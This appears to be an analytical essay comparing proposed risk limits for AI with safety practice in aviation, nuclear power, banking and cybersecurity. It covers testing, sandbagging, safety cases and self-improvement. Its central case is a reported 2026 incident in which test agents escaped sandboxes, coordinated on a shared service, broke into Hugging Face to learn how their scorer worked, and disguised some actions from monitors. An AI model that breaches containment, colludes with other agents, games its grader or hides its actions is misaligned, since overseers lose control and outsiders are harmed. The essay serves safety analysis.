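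Assessors then rate each scenario's severity on a six-level scale, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and place its likelihood in a band. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands because an exact probability for something that has never happened would suggest knowledge that nobody has. A spreadsheet, still in early user testing in April 2025, combines the results into a report card.

Broad bands are sensible for deciding which danger to work on first, but less useful for checking a limit. A scenario in the band from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 could have a probability anywhere from a tenth of the hazardous limit to ten times it.

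### Three million tasks

The other way to check a limit is to test the agent. By the 3/p rule, showing 95% confidence in a limit of one in a million takes about three million representative tasks without a failure:

| Severity | Failure-free tasks needed | Time at 100 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 300 | 3 days |
| Major | 30,000 | 10 months |
| Hazardous | 3 million | 82 years |
| Catastrophic | 300 million | 8,200 years |

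The times in the last column look hopeless, but they are for one agent, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a simulated task costs $1, three million of them cost $3 million, which a large developer could easily afford. For the hazardous limit, then, the number of tests isn't the main obstacle. (The catastrophic limit would cost $300 million for every version of the agent.)

The figure of three million assumes that the testing goes perfectly. If the agent fails once, the developer needs about 4.7 million tasks for the same confidence. If an automatic checker detects only half of the failures, the developer needs six million tasks with no detected failure. If the tasks are 3,000 situations repeated with different names and amounts, they may provide little more evidence than 3,000 tests, which support a limit of only 1 in 1,000.

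A bigger problem is that real tasks differ from test tasks. Perhaps 1 in 1,000 of the agent's real tasks is of a kind that no tester thought of, and the agent causes a hazardous failure in 1 in 100 of those. Its failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit, even if it never fails at anything the developer tested. The company can reduce the problem by building tests from its own records and by having the agent only propose actions for a while, with staff carrying them out. But the company's records don't cover software or types of fraud that first appear next year.

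The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would at work, or deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. More tests of the same kind might not reveal this. Car regulators had a similar problem with simpler software when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A company could likewise compare the agent's mistakes in tests with its mistakes at work. This is easy for minor failures, which may happen every day, but almost impossible for a failure expected once in 27 years.

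Touzet and colleagues treat routine sandbagging as a possible future limitation and argue that risk modelling is still useful today. This is a fair reply if the estimates only guide where a developer spends its safety budget. It is less convincing if a model's release depends on the estimates, because the developer would first have to show that the model wasn't sandbagging.

Even an accurate failure rate may not stay accurate. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Developers often replace their models, and companies keep giving the models new tools. If the agent is replaced every two months, each version completes about 6,000 tasks for one company. If none of those tasks fails, that supports a limit of about 1 failure in 2,000 tasks.

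The company could fix the agent's version, list its permitted uses and test it again after any change, as aircraft manufacturers do with their software. This could work for the agent, though the company would have to wait longer for improvements. It works much less well for a general-purpose model, which has no list of permitted uses.

Touzet and colleagues suggest treating every estimate as temporary and updating it with new tests and incidents. Developers would also watch warning signs, each with its own limit. For the agent, one sign might be how many times it tries to pay an unapproved account. Monitors would see these attempts far more often than a ruined company, so they could notice a change in days.

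### Attackers who learn

The 3/p rule treats each task as an independent trial, but fraudsters learn from their failures. If a fraudster's first attempt to trick the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and that chance never changes, the fraudster has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about an 18% chance in 200. If each failure instead makes the next attempt 2% more likely to succeed, those chances rise to about 27% and 93%.

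Cybersecurity specialists have tried for years to put numbers on this kind of risk, partly because insurers need them. A widely used method called FAIR expresses the risk in money, for example as an expected loss per year. According to Touzet and colleagues, FAIR calculations often assume that risks are independent and that extreme losses are very rare, so they can understate the worst cases. Analysts are also short of data because companies keep many break-ins secret, and the available data go out of date as attackers change their methods.

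American nuclear regulators specify the kind of attackers that a plant must be able to resist, including their number and weapons, and mostly avoid estimating how often attackers will strike. The operator has to show that the plant can resist them. A developer could do the same for the agent by hiring skilled people to attack it for a month with a fixed budget. Passing this test would be evidence that an outsider could check, though it wouldn't give a failure rate.

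### Experts who disagree

Where tests and records can't supply a probability, analysts have to ask experts to estimate it. Touzet and colleagues report a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies three probabilities: that the dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. One expert might answer 50%, 10% and 1%, and another 90%, 50% and 10%. Their answers to each question differ by at most a factor of ten, but the first expert's result is 1 in 2,000 and the second's is about 1 in 22, or 90 times as high.

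Developers also have a reason to prefer the first expert. Koessler and colleagues expect a numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates with a "veneer of plausibility". They suggest giving each step of a scenario to different assessors, including outsiders, so nobody can easily steer the final figure. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors compare their reasoning and then take the highest reasonable estimate. This is cautious, but it doesn't show which expert was right.

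Experts may give better answers to a narrower question. Touzet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Murray in which cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve, then estimated how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete one particular step of an attack. This connects test scores to risk more directly than asking about disasters in general, but the estimates are still the experts' opinions about what attackers would do.

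Experts can practise on questions with known answers and learn to correct for overconfidence, but rare disasters give them almost no feedback. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 100,000, ten years will probably pass without one, and neither will have learned much about whose estimate was closer.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which aims to keep submarines watertight, does not use probabilistic assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. It requires evidence that someone can check, such as the tested strength of a hull. An AI regulator could reasonably reject probabilistic estimates for the catastrophic row in the agent's table, while accepting test results for the minor and major rows.

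### Are the limits for AI too weak?

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, think AI developers have already lowered the standards that nuclear and defence engineers built over decades. They are mainly concerned with military use, but they expect weak military standards to spread to civilian systems.

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis, believed that in a democracy technologists should only measure risks, and society should decide whether to accept them. In AI, the same companies measure the risks and decide whether to accept them. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race with China has made this easier to excuse.

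They also object to how AI developers use engineering terms. Engineers normally start from a limit and then write a safety case to show that a system meets it. Many industries state the limit as a "safety integrity level". Protective equipment at level 1 may fail 1% to 10% of the times it has to act, and at level 4, 0.001% to 0.01%. (The hypothetical filter for the agent, which misses 1 in 20 hidden instructions, would be at level 1.) Google DeepMind's framework instead described using a safety case to set a target. Other proposed safety cases for AI would show that a model does not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying how large or how unlikely. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since revised their frameworks, but their main thresholds still describe models' abilities rather than probabilities.

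Khlaaf and Myers West also object to testing a model without reference to a particular use. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody can get approval for a "vehicle" in general. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore think a model's scores on general tasks show very little about whether it is safe for gathering intelligence or choosing military targets. They cite Israel's use of AI to help select targets in Gaza as a case of an army using insufficiently tested systems.

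Their paper shows convincingly that AI's limits are vaguer than those of older industries. It is harder to show that they are also looser, because a capability threshold contains no probability to compare with aviation's 10⁻⁹. A developer that acts early and has excellent safeguards might keep the risk very low, but outsiders have no stated figure to check this against.

Koessler and colleagues wrote before this criticism appeared, but their paper contains the main defence of capability thresholds, which is that tests of ability are more reliable than estimates of risk. The tests can also trigger a quick response, such as a pause. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define acceptable risk, and they don't claim that companies should make the final decision.

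The two sides therefore agree that society should set the limits, and disagree mostly about what to rely on until it does. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that agreeing on limits can take years or decades. For military and other safety-critical equipment, they would keep the existing standards. This is persuasive because a missile or a reactor already has safety requirements, whatever software it contains. Their approach is less helpful for a general-purpose model that anyone can buy. Such a model has no older limit, so removing its capability threshold might leave it with none at all.

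## Can some AI failures be excluded by design?

Deterministic rules are attractive for AI because they don't depend on failure statistics. One example is the rule that a nuclear reactor must be able to shut down even if its strongest control rod is stuck.

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs some firm guarantees because all five industries they studied combine such guarantees with probabilities, though in different proportions. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Banks estimate most risks statistically but must also pass stress tests in which regulators assume, for example, a severe recession. Even the US Navy, which certifies its submarines without probabilities, uses them to assess new technology such as lithium-ion batteries.

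The claim is weaker for cybersecurity. Touzet and colleagues' main example is a scoring system that rates the severity of a software flaw and largely ignores how likely anyone is to exploit it, but a severity score is still not a guarantee. This matters because cybersecurity is probably the closest of the five fields to AI, since both face opponents who look for ways around the defences.

Touzet and colleagues also want stricter rules than the older industries have. They think some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, whereas nuclear designers need only show that an accident is extremely unlikely. An incident in the summer of 2026 showed that AI developers are still some way from meeting even the older industries' rules.

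### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so it relied heavily on containment. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with other agents.

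However, agents sometimes needed to install software, so they had access to an internal service that stored it. Many agents shared this service, which had its own internet connection. They discovered that they could leave messages for each other there, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet through it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

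Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Many were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had found a way to cheat, but believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

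For METR's investigation, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise. The investigators did not check OpenAI's own report, which is the main source for how the company responded.

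### No catastrophe from a single failure

To follow aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures, an AI developer would have to assume that any one thing can go wrong and show that it would not cause a catastrophe. These failures would include a wrong network setting, a stolen password and a bad decision by the engineer on call.

It would also have to include the model. Since nobody can rule out a particular behaviour, the developer would assume that the model does the most harmful thing it can, and show that something else would stop it. Researchers call this AI control. Misbehaviour by thousands of copies of a model would count as one failure, because the copies have the same weights and might all misbehave for the same reason.

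Limiting what an AI system can do can exclude some failures by design. If a bank limits the invoice-paying agent from the previous section to spending $10,000 a day, the agent can't empty the company's account overnight, whatever it does. The bank has to enforce the cap on its own computers, where the agent can't change it.

No developer has publicly shown that its most capable models would pass this test. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, so it was not a catastrophe by aviation's definition, and the agents needed several flaws to carry it out. But those flaws would probably count as one failure under aviation's rules, because they were not independent. The same model was looking for all of them, and each one it found helped it reach the next.

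OpenAI has since adopted a similar principle for its networks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new controls under which one compromised program or service should not be enough to give access to the internet. Containment still failed in September, when the configuration error let a research model reach the internet, but monitors caught it.

### Layers that failed together

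Defence in depth would require a developer to have several protections, each able to work after the others have failed. OpenAI had several in July, at least on paper:

| Protection | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | The shared software service had its own connection |
| Isolation from other agents | The agents turned the same service into a message board |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | OpenAI did not run it on these tests |
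| Safeguards used in OpenAI's products | OpenAI did not apply them to these tests |
| Staff who could stop a test | In June they traced suspicious activity to the test but decided that it could continue |

The first two protections depended on one service, much as the vessel's two pumps depended on one cable. Staff also had warnings in late May, when an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a break-in at the software service in early July did not realize the significance of what the team had seen. They had the service repaired and testing resumed on July 7, but by the next day agents were on the internet again.

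The message board weakened the remaining barriers further. Suppose that two barriers each have a flaw that an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding. If 1,200 agents work separately, and each must find both flaws by itself, the chance that any of them gets through is about 1 in 800. If an agent that finds the first flaw tells the others, all 1,200 can work on the second. The chance that they get through both is then

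(1 − 0.999^1,200)² ≈ 0.49.

The barriers are the same in both cases, but communication makes a break-in about 400 times as likely.

OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network isolation around its riskiest work. It also monitors the reasoning and actions of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

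An hour would probably have been quick enough in July, because the agents spent more than two days on the message board before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

Monitoring also depends more on the model than a wall depends on a pump. It works best when a model writes down what it intends to do, so a model that learned to hide its intentions could defeat both its alignment training and its monitors at once. METR found that agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different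 records.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) objected to relying on methods like these because "detection is not prevention". No company scored higher than C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The objection is fair if an alert only leads to a report, but not if it stops a test in time to prevent harm.

OpenAI therefore meets the rule better than it did in July, though how much better is unclear. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October.

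### Eliminating the worst sequences

Reactor designers must practically eliminate unacceptable outcomes. For an AI developer, these might include a model escaping the developer's control or helping someone make a nerve agent. To practically eliminate them, the developer would have to list every sequence of events that could lead to such an outcome and show that each sequence is impossible or extremely unlikely.

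Even drawing up the list is hard, because a general-purpose model has so many uses and its successor may have abilities nobody expected. Touzet and colleagues add that models can find ways around a rule, and that nobody can directly test for a catastrophic loss of control.

A developer can make some sequences of events nearly impossible by leaving out something they require. OpenAI, for example, now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. But this depends on network settings and staff, so an escape would not be physically impossible by the IAEA's standard. A computer cluster with no outside connection would come closer to meeting that standard. However, its isolation would offer much less protection once the developer released the model, and developers train most models in order to sell access to them.

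The remaining option is to show that the sequence is extremely unlikely, which is difficult because of the testing and estimation problems described in the previous section. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) concluded that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities. Developers have added safeguards since then, but no developer appears to have shown practical elimination for a general-purpose model. Practical elimination is more realistic for narrow uses, such as the nuclear regulators' example of an AI system that sets a pump's speed within fixed limits.

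### Proving that an AI system is safe

Touzet and colleagues want much more research on AI whose safety people can verify, so that developers could offer firm guarantees against the worst harms. The best-known proposal is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It has three parts, which might work as follows for an AI system that controls the chemical vessel's cooling.

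The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would consist of equations that relate pump speed to water flow and the vessel's temperature, including when a pump breaks. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as a temperature that stays below the vessel's limit. The verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model covers. If the world model contains probabilities, the verifier can also give a limit on the probability of failure.

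The obvious objection is that the world model will never be complete. If the equations leave out a leaking valve, the proof doesn't apply to a vessel whose valve leaks. The gap is much larger for an agent that gives people advice, since its world model would have to describe how they might react. Researchers at Anthropic think that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety in the real world is "probably infeasible".

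Supporters can reply that Dalrymple and colleagues claim safety only relative to the world model, and that a model can be conservative without being complete. The vessel's equations could allow for any leak up to a certain size. Sensors could check whether the vessel was behaving as the equations predicted, and a simple backup could take over if it was not. This is a good answer for the vessel, which has a safe state to return to, but it is less convincing for an agent working on the internet. Nobody knows how to write equations for everything such an agent might affect, and stopping it may not undo what it has already done.

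Bloomfield and Rushby raise a different objection, that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps they identify in engineering a safety-critical system: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them. It doesn't explicitly cover the steps they consider hardest and most prone to failure, which are finding the hazards, checking that the requirements deal with all of them, and making the overall case for safety. A verifier could have proved that MCAS on the 737 MAX met its specification, and the aircraft would still have crashed.

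They treat the proposal as an exception among plans for AI safety. They think most other plans provide only weak assurance and try to fix a model by adjusting that same model, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They would instead put a simpler, well-understood guard around the model. The guard wouldn't need information about how the model works, just as a reactor's protection system needs only a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow.

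### What a safety case adds

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case requires the developer to connect each piece of evidence to a claim, so that someone else can find the weak points, but it doesn't make the system safer by itself.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training runs. In the AI news commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure that this would be enough but thought that full implementation would be a great improvement. It makes sense to start with training, because a safety case written only for release would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release.

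OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, when it also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
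- models have not tried it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If a safety case needed all four claims and they were independent, assessors who were 95% sure of each could be only about 81% sure of the conclusion. To be 99.9% sure of the conclusion, they would need to be about 99.975% sure of each claim. But the claims aren't independent. A lack of observed attempts is reassuring only if monitors could have detected any, so an error in the last claim would also weaken the two before it.

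People who write a safety case may also look mainly for evidence that supports it. Leveson thinks they should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues warn about replacing an untestable claim with a testable one. For example, "the model will not sabotage its developer" might become "the model did not sabotage its developer in 500 tests", which is easier to show but much weaker.

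Bloomfield and Rushby favour safety cases, but warn that those who assure AI systems can address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the right risks, or fail to explain their conclusions to the public. They also think developers define the system too narrowly. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software by itself. At OpenAI in July, the relevant system included the model, the shared software service and the staff on call.

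A nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator, whereas OpenAI still decides for itself whether its safety case is good enough. Its assessors can publish their conclusions, but thezvi argues that they have less than the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI does support mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, as Lehane (2026) set out in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

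### Is self-improving AI like a chain reaction?

Developers use AI to help build their next models. If better models speed up the research that produces still better models, each advance could help bring about the next, as in a chain reaction. According to thezvi, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere warned in September 2026 that AI might soon automate its own development, with a risk that people would lose control.

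The counterpart of k, a reactor's multiplication factor, would be how much further improvement each improvement causes. Suppose that a gain in research ability leads to another gain k times as large, which leads to a third, and so on. If k stays below 1, the total is

1 ÷ (1 − k)

times the original gain, the same formula as for a stray neutron in stored fuel. Self-improvement would double the original gain at a k of 0.5 and multiply it by ten at 0.9. At 1 or above, the gains would keep coming for as long as k stayed there.

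There appears to be no accepted measurement of this k. In November 2026 OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time. Such data can show how fast models are improving at predicting text, but not how much of the improvement is due to AI. AI developers also keep adding chips, money and staff, which can speed up progress without raising k, just as a stronger neutron source makes subcritical fuel give off more neutrons. k is also different from the share of research that AI does, because a model could write nearly all of a company's code and hardly speed up its progress if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips.

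The comparison is most useful for thinking about delays. Operators can control a reactor only because a few neutrons are released late. In AI, the delays come from training runs, safety reviews and data centre construction. If each cycle of improvement makes AI 10% better at research and takes three months, its research ability doubles in about 22 months. If the cycle takes a week, it doubles in about seven weeks. A developer that automated the slow steps could lose most of its time to react, even if each cycle brought the same improvement as before. This is a reason to keep some delays, such as OpenAI's reviews between stages of development.

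In other ways AI is unlike a reactor. Physicists can count neutrons and calculate k for a particular arrangement of fuel, but research ability consists of many skills that may improve at different rates. Designers of power reactors must also show that the chain reaction weakens as the reactor heats up. AI progress may slow as the easier discoveries run out or chips become scarce, but nobody has designed these limits or shown that they would take effect before an AI system did serious harm.

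Keeping k low would not be enough to make AI safe, either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not improving themselves at the time, but unlike neutrons, they looked for gaps in the safeguards and told each other where the gaps were.
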